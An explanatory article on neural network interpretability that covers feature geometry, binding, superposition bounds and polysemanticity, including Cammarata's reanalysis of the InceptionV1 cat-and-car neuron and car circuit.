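In the formula, m1 is a point on the first feature's curve or surface, and f1 places that point in activation space. If every curve is a ray, the formula reduces to the ordinary weighted sum. The researchers don't claim that networks satisfy the formula. When they trained sparse autoencoders on curved features, the autoencoders typically broke each curve into overlapping pieces, so no single learned direction revealed the curve.

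The onion is the only case here that remains a counterexample after Olah's reply. Its vectors add, but their length encodes position, so doubling a token's vector moves the token to another position instead of making it more intense. So far, this has been found only in small GRUs on one artificial task, and the largest of these networks stored positions linearly. Csordás and colleagues point out that large language models also have to fit very many features into a limited space, but they didn't test any of these models. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) suggests, as a working hypothesis, that length carries information about grammatical structure in some transformers. The hypothesis may not apply to models with RMSNorm, the type of normalization used in Llama.

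### The binding problem

Addition causes a difficulty even if every feature is a perfect direction. Suppose a picture shows a red square and a blue circle, and the network adds one vector for each property:

red + square + blue + circle

A picture of a blue square and a red circle gives the same sum of feature vectors as a picture of a red square and a blue circle. The sum encodes which properties are present but not which belong together, a limitation known as the binding problem. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) illustrates it with a duck perched on a capybara, which gives the same sum as a capybara perched on a duck.

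One solution is to use a separate direction for every combination, such as "red square". Ten colors and ten shapes then need 100 directions instead of 20, and the directions for "red square" and "red circle" don't reflect that both are red.

A more economical solution separates fillers from roles. In this example, the shapes are the roles and the colors fill them. *Creating Intelligence* (2026) traces the idea to Paul Smolensky, who proposed in 1990 to combine a filler f and a role r by their tensor product, f ⊗ r. For two vectors, this is a table that contains every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r. Let red and square both be (1, 0), and blue and circle both be (0, 1), with the colors and shapes in separate spaces. Then

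red ⊗ square + blue ⊗ circle has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1)

blue ⊗ square + red ⊗ circle has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0)

The two pictures now have different representations. We find the color of the square by multiplying the table by the vector for "square". The first table gives (1, 0), which is red, and the second gives (0, 1), which is blue. This step, called unbinding, is linear. It works whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

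Wattenberg and Viégas also describe binding by matrices. The network stores A × red + B × blue, where the matrix A marks the color of the square and the matrix B marks the color of the circle. The two methods are closely related because, if a network flattens the table into a list and applies a matrix W to fit it into its activation space, each role multiplies its filler by its own matrix.

#### Binding across tokens

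A transformer has a separate activation vector for each token, which makes it easier to represent which property belongs to which object. In "a red square and a blue circle", attention can copy "red" to the position of "square". The model can also mark which items belong together. According to *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), earlier studies often found that language models rely on order. For example, if box B is the second box mentioned, the model looks up the second fruit. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) finds that models combine order with two other signals.

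The difficulty arises again when one token takes part in two relations, such as "food" when Alice prepares it and Bob eats it. *Slot Machines* (2026) notes that open-source models struggle to encode two such bindings on one token.

If networks do bind by matrices, the same concept will have several directions, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. For example, if a layer adds a matrix A times the previous token's vector to the current one, toxic content has the direction v when it is in the current token and Av when it is in the previous one. A sparse autoencoder would list v and Av as two features, and a probe could succeed by using Av even if the next word depended mainly on v. This is one possible reason why good probes can make poor steering vectors, though Wattenberg and Viégas describe it as speculative.

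### A proposal to unify binding with linear features

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that activation vectors in general are sums of fillers bound to roles:

h = W × (f1 ⊗ r1 + f2 ⊗ r2 + …) + b

Tensor product representations, which treat an activation as a sum of fillers bound to roles, may explain why several common methods work. If two sentences differ only in their subject, subtracting one activation from the other cancels everything else, so the same change of subject gives the same difference vector in every sentence. A linear probe for the subject performs unbinding, which recovers the filler from its role. A sparse autoencoder can have one direction for each pair of a filler and a role.

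Zhang and McCoy tested the proposal on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. For three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, the fitted formula explained more than 60% of the variance in the activations at the sentence's final period. For three embedding models, it explained more than 90%. Probes calculated from the formula were about as accurate as trained ones. Zhang and McCoy also used the formula to predict how activations would differ between two sentences. Interventions based on these predictions had almost exactly the same effects as interventions with real activations, with correlations of at least 0.9998.

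These results are weaker evidence for fillers and roles than they appear. For the interventions, Zhang and McCoy used filler vectors with 128 entries and role vectors with four, but the sentences contain only 82 different fillers and three roles. The fitted filler vectors can therefore all be linearly independent, and so can the role vectors. In that case, W can turn each pair, such as "actor as subject", into any vector, and the formula only requires the activation to be a sum with one vector per pair. This is the ordinary weighted-sum claim with pairs as features, and the results for the steps between sentences, the probes and the interventions would all follow from it too.

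The proposal is distinctive in holding that "actor as subject" and "actor as object" should share a filler, so that a network's vector for one pair can be predicted from those for other pairs. Zhang and McCoy tested this in an exploratory experiment and found that the formula still worked for pairs they had left out when fitting it. However, they specified the roles by hand and used sentences with a single fixed structure, so it isn't known whether the formula would work for ordinary text.

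The formula also covers the onion, where each role is a number, such as 1 for the first position and 0.5 for the second, and the network adds each token's vector multiplied by that number. Numbers are vectors with one entry, so no two of them are linearly independent, and linear unbinding is impossible. In Zhang and McCoy's own GRUs and a related type of network, linear probes similarly couldn't fully recover the stored sequences, but the networks still repeated or reversed the sequences almost perfectly when the formula's approximation replaced the memory.

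## Superposition: storing more features than there are neurons

The onion networks of Csordás and colleagues saved space by encoding position as length. A layer can also give every feature its own direction and save space by using more directions than it has dimensions. This is called superposition, and many researchers suspect it is a cause of polysemantic neurons.

A space with d dimensions can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a layer represents more features than that, some of their directions overlap, and a readout of one feature picks up part of the others. This error is called interference, and superposition is useful only if interference stays small.

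### Three features in two dimensions

Take three vectors of length one, 120 degrees apart:

w1 = (1, 0), w2 = (−0.5, 0.87), w3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of the vectors w1, w2 and w3 is −0.5. Let each feature xi be 1 when active and 0 otherwise, and let the activation vector be h = x1w1 + x2w2 + x3w3. To read feature 1, we compute w1 · h, and likewise for the others.

| Active features | Readouts of features 1, 2 and 3 | After a ReLU |
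|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the feature is recovered exactly. With two, the ReLU leaves the right features at half strength. With all three, the vectors cancel, so no decoder can distinguish the result from an input with no active features.

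Sparsity makes these errors tolerable. If each of three features is independently active on 1% of inputs, 99% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one. If each is active on half of the inputs, only 43% do.

An alternative to the triangle is to give two features perpendicular directions and drop the third. If p is the probability that a feature is active, the triangle's average squared error, summed over the three features, is 1.5p²(1 + p). If we drop a feature and always guess p for it, the error is p(1 − p). At p = 0.01 the triangle's error is about 65 times smaller. The two errors are equal at p = 1/3, and above that dropping a feature gives the smaller error.

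The advantage depends on the ReLU. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the error of linear readouts. This bound implies that no linear readout of three such features from two dimensions can do better on average than dropping one of the features, however we place the vectors.

### The toy model of 2022

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would find such arrangements. Their toy network compresses a list of features x into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

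h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, and the network uses the same vector to write the feature and to read it. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes

L = sum of Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features and inputs

where the importance Iᵢ determines how heavily errors in feature i count. With five features of decreasing importance and two dimensions, the network learned these solutions:

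| Sparsity | Features represented | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | the two most important | perpendicular |
| 80% | the four most important | two pairs of opposite directions |
| 90% | all five | a pentagon |

Without the ReLU, the network represented only as many features as it had dimensions, whatever the sparsity. The reason is visible in the loss of this linear version, which has roughly two parts:

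sum of Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + sum of Iⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² over pairs i ≠ j

Representing another feature lowers the first part but raises the second if its direction overlaps with others. In a linear network, the decrease never outweighs the increase from overlap. With a ReLU and one fully active feature, each term in the second part becomes Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ)². Negative overlaps then add nothing to the second part, and a negative bias b can cancel small positive ones, although it also shrinks the readout of features that are present.

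The network switched abruptly between solutions, much as the best choice in the example above switches at p = 1/3. Elhage and colleagues compared this to a phase change in physics. They also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature received:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / sum over all j of (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ divided by its length. For the triangle this is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the fractions clustered at values that match simple shapes, such as 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/4 for tetrahedra. When features tended to occur together, the network preferred to make them perpendicular, and when they never occurred together, it preferred opposite directions.

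The paper said the geometry of these shapes might be "too elegant to be true" and that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

Later theory confirmed the role of sparsity but not the importance of the shapes. Shi and colleagues describe a simpler model by Scherlis and colleagues that replaces the ReLU with a quadratic function. In that model, features share dimensions only if their kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a bell curve. Kurtosis is high when most of the variation comes from rare, large values. A yes/no feature exceeds 3 if it is active on fewer than about 21% of inputs or more than 79%. Below the threshold, each feature gets either a whole dimension or nothing. This model tends to form one large block of overlapping directions, whereas the ReLU network forms small polygons.

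Prieto and colleagues, also in the survey, found that overlap between correlated features can help reconstruction, because the presence of one feature is evidence for the other. Networks trained on data with correlated features formed clusters and circles similar to those in language models, so some of the circles in the previous section could have arisen this way.

### Adding features in and reading them out

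In 2022, Elhage and colleagues assumed that if a network represents a feature linearly, the next layer can also read it linearly. Garg and colleagues separate these two properties. They use "linear representation" to mean that the activation vector h is a weighted sum of feature vectors, and "linear accessibility" to mean that linear probes can read the features from h. Let zᵢ be the value of feature i, aᵢ the vector that the network adds for it, and bᵢ its probe. Linear accessibility requires bᵢ · h to be within ε of zᵢ on every input.

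They then ask how many neurons d a layer needs for m features if at most k are active at once, with values between −1 and 1. For nonlinear readout, the answer comes from compressed sensing, an older field of mathematics that studies how to recover sparse lists of numbers from a few measurements. For linear readout, they proved an upper bound (a number of neurons that is enough) and a lower bound (a number that every design needs). The last two columns show how each bound grows from a starting point of a million features with 10 active:

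| Readout | Neurons, up to a constant factor | Twice as many active features | A thousand times as many features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, enough | k log(m/k) | × 1.9 | × 1.6 |
| Linear, enough | k² log m | × 4 | × 1.5 |
| Linear, needed | (k² / log k) log(m/k) | × 2.9 | × 1.6 |

With either linear or nonlinear readout, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. As more features are active at once, the number of neurons needed grows roughly proportionally for nonlinear readout but nearly quadratically for linear readout.

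The proof of the upper bound also gives a constant. With random directions, 4k² ln(m)/ε² neurons are enough. An error below 0.5 is sufficient to tell whether a yes/no feature is present, so we can set ε = 0.5:

| Features | Active at once | Neurons that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | about 22,100 |
| 1 billion | 10 | about 33,200 |
| 1 million | 20 | about 88,400 |
| 1 million | 100 | about 2.2 million |

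In the last row, giving each feature its own neuron would take fewer neurons. Better constructions may need fewer neurons than these, but the lower bound limits the possible reduction as k grows.

### Why linear readout costs more

A probe for feature i gives

bᵢ · h = zᵢ (bᵢ · aᵢ) + sum of zⱼ (bᵢ · aⱼ) over the other active features j

Up to k other features may be active, and their interference terms may all have the same sign. Keeping each overlap bᵢ · aⱼ below ε/k is enough to keep the total below ε in every case. Since the overlaps of random unit vectors are typically about 1/√d, d has to be at least about k²/ε². The factor log m comes from requiring the bound on overlaps to hold for every pair of features at once.

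The lower bound has to exclude cleverer designs too, including those in which a feature's probe differs from its vector. Garg and colleagues put all the overlaps bᵢ · aⱼ into a matrix with m rows and m columns. Its diagonal entries are close to 1, and its rank is at most d, because all the vectors lie in d dimensions. The proof then has four steps:

1. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a matrix of low rank with ones on its diagonal must have a large entry somewhere else.
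2. If d is too small, this applies to every group of about m/(4k) features, so each group contains a pair with an overlap above ε/k.
3. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and lines, implies that there are then very many such pairs. Some probe must overlap this much with at least 2k other features.
4. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign. An input that activates just those k features pushes the probe's error above ε.

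A nonlinear decoder can avoid this problem by decoding all the features together. The compressed sensing method finds the list z with the smallest sum of absolute values that reproduces h. In the triangle, we can also use the constraints that no feature is negative and at most two are active. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three vectors for red, green and blue. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) land on the same point, but if at most two of the colors are present, each point has only one possible set of strengths. The activation for features 1 and 2 can then only come from (1, 1, 0), even though their linear readouts are both 0.5. A linear probe can't make this correction, because its weights are the same whichever other features are active.

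A ReLU at the end of each probe improves the estimate of a feature's strength, but it doesn't improve the lower bound for detecting yes/no features. A ReLU never reverses the order of two values, so if a threshold separates active from inactive cases after the ReLU, some threshold also separates them before it. In the triangle, for example, a threshold of 0.25 on the raw readout detects each feature correctly when at most two are active.

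The bounds also don't require the feature vectors to be nearly perpendicular. Suppose the unit vectors cᵢ, a* and b* are all nearly perpendicular, and we use cᵢ + 3a* to write feature i and cᵢ + 3b* to read it. Any two feature vectors then have a cosine of about 0.9, and each has a cosine of only about 0.1 with its own probe. The readout still works if the layer is wider by a constant factor, because a* and b* are nearly perpendicular. Garg and colleagues show that this can't happen if all the vectors have a length close to one. Without that limit on length, similar directions don't prove that two features interfere.

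### Every combination or most combinations

The number of neurons needed grows nearly quadratically with the number of active features because the guarantee must hold for every combination of them. Suppose a layer has d = 10,000 neurons and 100 active features, with overlaps of about 1/√d = 0.01. If all the interference has the same sign, it adds up to about 1, as much as the signal. If the signs are random, most of it cancels and the total is typically about 0.1.

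Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that, in the toy model with yes/no features and well-spread directions, the readout almost always identifies a random set of active features correctly, even when the set contains on the order of d/log m features. For the readout to succeed on every possible set, the number of active features can only be on the order of √d.

One of their examples has 50 features in 25 dimensions, with every overlap equal to 1/7 or −1/7. Their theorem shows that, with a suitable bias, the readout correctly identifies every combination of up to three active features, but that no bias works for every combination of up to four. They also show a combination of six that the readout identifies correctly. A language model needs to do well on the text it usually sees, so the random case may be more relevant, though features in real text don't occur independently.

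### What a later layer can compute with

A network also has to combine features, for example to detect that a text is both French and formal. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) compares three definitions of linear representation for yes/no features. In each, r is the feature's readout vector, which may include a constant term.

| Definition | What it requires | Where errors may occur |
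|---|---|---|
| Weak | r · h is higher for every input with the feature than for any input without it | the two groups may be arbitrarily close |
| ε-linear | r · h is within ε of 1 if the feature is present and of 0 if it is absent | at most ε on every input |
| ReLU-linear | ReLU(r · h) is close to 1 or 0 on average, counting all features together | rare inputs may have large errors |

The ε-linear definition matches linear accessibility and is the one suited to further computation. A neuron can compute "A and B" by adding the two readouts, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU. With ε = 0.1, its output is between 0.8 and 1.2 if both features are present and at most 0.2 otherwise, so the next layer can easily separate the two cases.

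This guarantee doesn't hold for weakly represented features. Hänni and colleagues imagine activations that fill a square, where feature A is present when the first coordinate is positive and feature B when the second is. Points with and without a feature can lie arbitrarily close together. A layer with finite weights can't widen every such gap, so no layer can give a readout of "A and B" that is always close to 1 when both features are present and close to 0 otherwise.

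Their theorem goes further and says that no MLP layer makes "A and B" even weakly readable. For this example, that is not correct. Three ReLU neurons can compute the smaller of the two coordinates:

min(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

This is positive exactly when both features are present. Weak representation is therefore a problem in practice because it has no margin. A tiny error in the activations can change the answer, and later layers may have to amplify very small differences.

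In the triangle with at most one active feature, the ReLU readout is perfect, while the best linear readout with a constant term has an error of 1/6. But the layer that applies the ReLU needs one neuron for every feature, so it loses the neurons that superposition saved. The definition of ReLU-linear features also limits only the average error, so a later computation may fail on some inputs.

### Storing features and computing new ones

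A layer can compute more outputs than it has neurons. In one construction by Hänni and colleagues, each neuron reads a random group of features and has a bias of −1, so it is active only if at least two features in its group are. To check whether features A and B are both present, we average all the neurons that read both. Other active features sometimes activate these neurons too, but when features are sparse, this happens rarely enough for the average to be accurate. One layer can represent the ANDs of all pairs of features in this way.

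The number of neurons in this construction grows only as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features, m. But as Shi and colleagues point out, (log₂ m)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features. The theorem therefore has little bearing on layers of realistic size.

Errors also build up over many layers unless the network corrects them. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares two ways to do this. Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute with layers that reduce interference, which lets a network of width d simulate a circuit of width about d^1.5. Adler and Shavit apply a threshold after each stage, which increases the circuit width to almost d². Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network of width 10,000 would allow about a million features with the first method and almost 100 million with the second.

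These numbers are far below the exponential number of features that a layer can store. Adler and Shavit explain that a layer of width d has only about d² weights to specify which new features it computes. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, a few layers can't specify many more than d² arbitrary ANDs. This limit applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list of ANDs. A particular list with a regular pattern, such as all pairs, can take fewer neurons.

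A layer's bias can matter as much as its width. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) finds that, for layers that compute ANDs, setting the bias at the midpoint reduces the number of features a layer tolerates to its fourth root, for example from a million to about 32.

### Whether trained networks use this capacity

The capacity results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Probes can't settle whether it does, either. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already makes the AND of every pair of features linearly readable, so a probe can read these ANDs from a layer that was never trained to compute them, even if no later layer uses them.

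Experiments described in the survey by Shi and colleagues show how easily a small network can seem to use superposition. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. It had a lower error than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the setup had slightly mixed the features in the target, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

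Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network on the unmixed task. With squared error as the loss, the network handled half of the features and ignored the rest. When they used the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the features shared neurons. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The network's width and sparsity allowed sharing in both cases, but whether training produced it depended on the loss.

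The survey describes a more indirect test for language models. Liu and colleagues predicted from a toy model that, when superposition is strong, the loss should be inversely proportional to a model's width. In open models, they found that the loss fell as width to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1. But they treated each token as a feature and examined only the final matrix, which turns activations into token scores, so the result doesn't show how many features the earlier layers store.

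All of these guarantees also assume that only a few features are active at once. Hänni and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was still an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

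## Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Polysemanticity is the observation that one neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated. Researchers proposed superposition, in which a layer linearly represents more features than it has dimensions, as one possible cause. Each can occur without the other, although people often use the two words interchangeably. In the two-neuron network with concepts A and B, both neurons respond to a mix of A and B, but the layer isn't in superposition because it has only two features. Two neurons could also store four features, with one in the positive direction and another in the negative direction of each neuron's axis. That layer is in superposition, but each direction represents only one feature.

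### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron belongs to InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To find out whether these have something in common, they used feature visualization, in which an optimizer repeatedly changes the pixels of an image to make the neuron more active. The resulting images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They concluded that the neuron wasn't detecting "some subtle shared feature".

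AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, explains the reasoning using sleekness as a hypothetical example. If the neuron detected sleek things, snakes and ferrets should activate it too. The site says that experiments of this kind found that only cats and cars did, but it doesn't cite any.

A test like this can rule out only shared properties that people have thought of, such as sleekness. Someone who had never heard of entropy might call a neuron polysemantic because it responds both to a gas heating up and to two gases mixing.

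Polysemantic neurons make a network's weights hard to interpret. A weight between two neurons with five meanings each could stand for any of 25 connections between meanings. Olah and colleagues hoped either to "unfold" such neurons into pure features or to train networks that don't have them.

### Superposition and the car circuit

The standard example of superposition comes from the same essay. One neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no equally pure car detector, and the car neuron feeds into several neurons that seemed to be mainly dog detectors. Because the network already had a clean car neuron, Olah and colleagues thought this mixing was "in some sense, deliberate". Mixing would save neurons, and a later layer could still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

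*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes how a later layer can recover a single feature from polysemantic neurons. Suppose neuron 1 responds to cars and dogs, and neuron 2 to cars and boats, each with an activation of 1. A later neuron that computes ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1) outputs 1 for a car, which activates both neurons, and 0 for a dog or a boat, which activates only one. Superposition is useful to the network only if some later computation recovers the features, so we should be able to find later neurons that combine polysemantic ones in this way.

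The hypothesis also predicts more mixing when features are rarer. Elhage and colleagues saw this in a toy network with ten features and five neurons. When each feature was active on 5% to 8% of inputs, the network represented eight features and every neuron was polysemantic. At 4% or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs and each neuron belongs to four of them, so each neuron responds to four features.

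### Which features share a dimension

In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) asked which features a network should mix. They define the capacity Cᵢ of feature i as the fraction of a dimension that it receives, which Elhage and colleagues had measured for features arranged in triangles and pentagons. The capacities can add up to at most the number of neurons. At the best allocation, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a whole dimension if extra capacity for it would reduce the loss by more than this amount, and nothing if it would reduce the loss by less.

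They worked this out for a network that has to compute v1x1² + v2x2² + …, where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. If the features' kurtosis k is above 3, the best capacity is

Cᵢ = (k − 1)/(k − 3) × vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3)

with negative values replaced by 0 and values above 1 replaced by 1. The number λ is whatever makes the capacities add up to the number of neurons. A yes/no feature that is active on about 8% of inputs has a kurtosis of about 11. For four such features and two neurons, λ = 1 gives this allocation:

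| Importance | Capacity |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 |

The most important feature has its own dimension, the middle two share one, and the network doesn't represent the last. The theory therefore predicts that features of middling importance will mix. It also predicts that widening a layer won't necessarily end the mixing, because features that the network previously left out may begin to share dimensions.

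The theory determines how features share dimensions, but not which individual neurons respond to more than one feature. In this model, the output is the squared length of the activation vector plus a constant, so rotating that vector doesn't change the output. The neurons' own axes matter only with other activation functions. Scherlis and colleagues tested several and found a similar pattern, with features represented fully, partially or not at all.

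### Features at an angle to the neurons

A neuron can also respond to several features when the layer has enough dimensions to give each feature its own. This happens in the two-neuron network, where a rotation would put A and B on separate axes. No rotation can do this for the triangle of three features in two dimensions. Because neurons respond to several features in both cases, we can't identify the cause from a neuron's responses alone. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the angles between features and by how well a decoder recovers them, without referring to neurons.

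ReLU favors lining features up with neurons, so this explanation needs a reason why training would leave them at an angle. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) suggests redundancy as one possibility. Some networks train with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step. If A had its own neuron, switching that neuron off would erase A. In the mixed network, neuron 2 alone still gives 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for neither, and fails only when both are present. Spreading features over several neurons thus protects them against noise, but it also mixes features within each neuron.

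### Accidents of training

Lecomte et al., in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that a neuron can come to respond to unrelated features by chance, even when there are more neurons than features, which they call incidental polysemanticity. Weights start out random, so one neuron may happen to be slightly more sensitive than any other to both dogs and airplanes. If training also penalizes the total size of the activations, each weight grows in proportion to its size, while the penalty subtracts the same amount from every weight. For each feature, all the weights except the largest shrink to zero, so that neuron can end up representing both dogs and airplanes.

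With n features and m neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting out strongest on the same neuron. There are about n²/2 pairs, which gives n²/(2m) collisions. In half of them, the two weights have the same sign, and interference pushes one feature off the neuron. In the other half, the signs are opposite. The ReLU at the output then removes the interference, and nothing separates the features. The expected number of mixed neurons is therefore about

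n² / (4m)

Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed with this formula, which gives 64 mixed neurons when there are 256 neurons and 4 when there are 4,096, or sixteen for every feature. Noise in the neurons can have a similar effect to the penalty.

The experiments used inputs with only one feature each, so two features on the same neuron never occurred together. If they often occurred together, the overlap would cause errors, and training might remove it. The surviving pairs also have opposite signs, so each pole of a neuron still has a single feature. This effect would disappear if researchers counted poles instead of neurons.

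### Codes without separate features

The explanations so far assume that each feature has a direction. A network could instead use its neurons like the digits of a binary number. Suppose two neurons represent a car as (1, 0), a tree as (0, 1) and a cat as (1, 1). Neuron 1 responds to both cars and cats, but the code for a cat isn't based on anything cats share with cars.

Adding activations would reveal such a code. If cars and trees were linear features, the sum of their vectors would represent a car and a tree together. In this code, the sum is (1, 1), which represents a cat. Scaling an activation vector is a related test, because it should make a linear feature stronger without changing its meaning. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* reports that scaling the activations of one InceptionV1 layer changed what later layers represented. This is some evidence for nonlinear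 codes, but a large enough change in scale can also push activations outside the range that later layers normally receive.

These causes can operate together, so the tests can only show which of them contributes to a given case:

| Cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Superposition | a decoder recovers more features than there are neurons, and later layers use them |
| Capacity allocation | the mixed features are of middling importance, and common features aren't mixed |
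| Features at an angle | one rotation gives every feature its own axis |
| Accidents of training | neurons stay mixed when there are more neurons than features, and the number falls in proportion to 1/m |
| Codes without separate features | adding or scaling activations changes their meaning |

### Cammarata's second look at the two examples

Cammarata helped find the car circuit in 2019 and was a co-author of *Zoom In*. In October 2026, he argued that they had misread both famous examples. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese account of the essay, neuron 4e:55 detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames, the fronts of cars and V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat all activate it. Round things, such as balls and wheels, push it the other way. (InceptionV1 uses ReLU, so these negative values exist only before the ReLU.)

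On this account, feature visualization caused the mistake. InceptionV1's training images include many cats and dogs, and an optimizer that maximizes the neuron's activation can increase it by adding whiskers and fur. Cammarata's team constrained the optimizer to stay close to the way real images activate the neuron, and also examined what suppresses the neuron most.

Foxes and flames are the kind of evidence the sleekness test requires, because they share the proposed property but are neither cats nor cars. They make the V shape a better explanation than an arbitrary mixture. That explanation would also have to account for the cat legs and for any V-shaped objects that fail to activate the neuron. *Zoom In* set a high standard for such claims. To show that certain neurons detect curves, it presented them with artificial curves, rotated images until one neuron stopped responding and the next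 one started, and rebuilt the detectors by setting the weights by hand. The same tests would work for V shapes.

#### The car-to-dog circuit

Cammarata objects to the car circuit because "nothing reads that combination". If the network had stored the car in a group of dog neurons, a later neuron should recombine their activations, like the one that computes ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1), but he found no such neuron.

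According to Leiphone, he traced gradients and cut connections, and found that the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. The car signal passes through them and continues into the circuits for both cars and dogs. The neurons had looked like dog neurons because InceptionV1's training images contain far more dogs than cars, so feature visualization tended to produce dogs.

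Nothing retrieves the stored features, which is good evidence against superposition in this circuit, because storing features that are never retrieved saves no neurons. This is little evidence about other circuits. But Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the same structure, so a widely accepted view of real networks had relied on one example more than most people realized.

### The retrained InceptionV1

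Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. The size of the model and its training data stayed the same, but 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were now easy to interpret.

This shows that a network of InceptionV1's size can learn from the same images without mixing its late neurons. It is less clear why the original neurons were mixed. Scherlis and colleagues had found that superposition is more common in some architectures than in others, so a change of architecture could have removed it. The last layer is also an easy case in one respect, because it has 1,024 neurons for 1,000 image classes and so may not need to represent many more features than it has neurons.

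Two further experiments tested the shortage of neurons more directly by varying how many the network had. Cammarata trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. Where a smaller network has one neuron for many kinds of car, a larger one has separate neurons for specific kinds. Leiphone reports that he also reduced an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. This layer has no residual stream that would let information bypass it. All ten neurons were interpretable, and one of them replaced ten curve detectors with different orientations.

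The features in the toy models are unrelated, so a network can only store them separately, mix them or drop them. Real features are often related, and the result suggests that a network short of neurons can also use one neuron for a general category, such as curves.

But an experiment on ten neurons in an early layer is not a decisive test of superposition, which should appear only when features are rare. Curves may be too common in images to be stored in superposition, and in the capacity theory, common features get a whole dimension or none. Narrowing a layer that detects rare objects would be a stronger test.

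Some evidence also suggests that examining neurons individually misses some features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found directions for curves that no single neuron detected, filling gaps in the known family of curve detectors. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into more specific parts. The additional curve detectors could come from superposition or from features at an angle to the neuron axes.

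Cammarata is more skeptical of such autoencoders. Leiphone reports that in his experiments, their features responded to a range of inputs several times as broad as the original neurons' range. Autoencoders can also find interpretable directions in networks with random weights, so the split neurons are weaker evidence than they might seem. Settling the question would require showing that later layers use the new curve directions.

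### Recursive generalization

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one function, extends it to something nearby, then extends the result again. In a language model, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Leiphone gives an example from vision, in which a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers comes to respond to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

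"iy" and "do it yourself" look unrelated in the finished neuron, but its training history can show whether it generalized from one to the other. If the two features landed on the same neuron by chance, both should have been strongest there from the start, with nothing connecting them. If the neuron generalized, it should have started responding to "diy" after "iy" and before "do it yourself". Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, which still produces messy late layers, and followed the least readable neurons he could find. He reports that they came to respond to neighboring concepts in this way.

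The order of the steps matters because, in hindsight, people can connect almost any two concepts through a few intermediate ones. A good control would measure how often people find an equally convincing path between two random concepts. Without one, it is hard to judge how strong the evidence from a plausible path between rapeseed and broccoli is.

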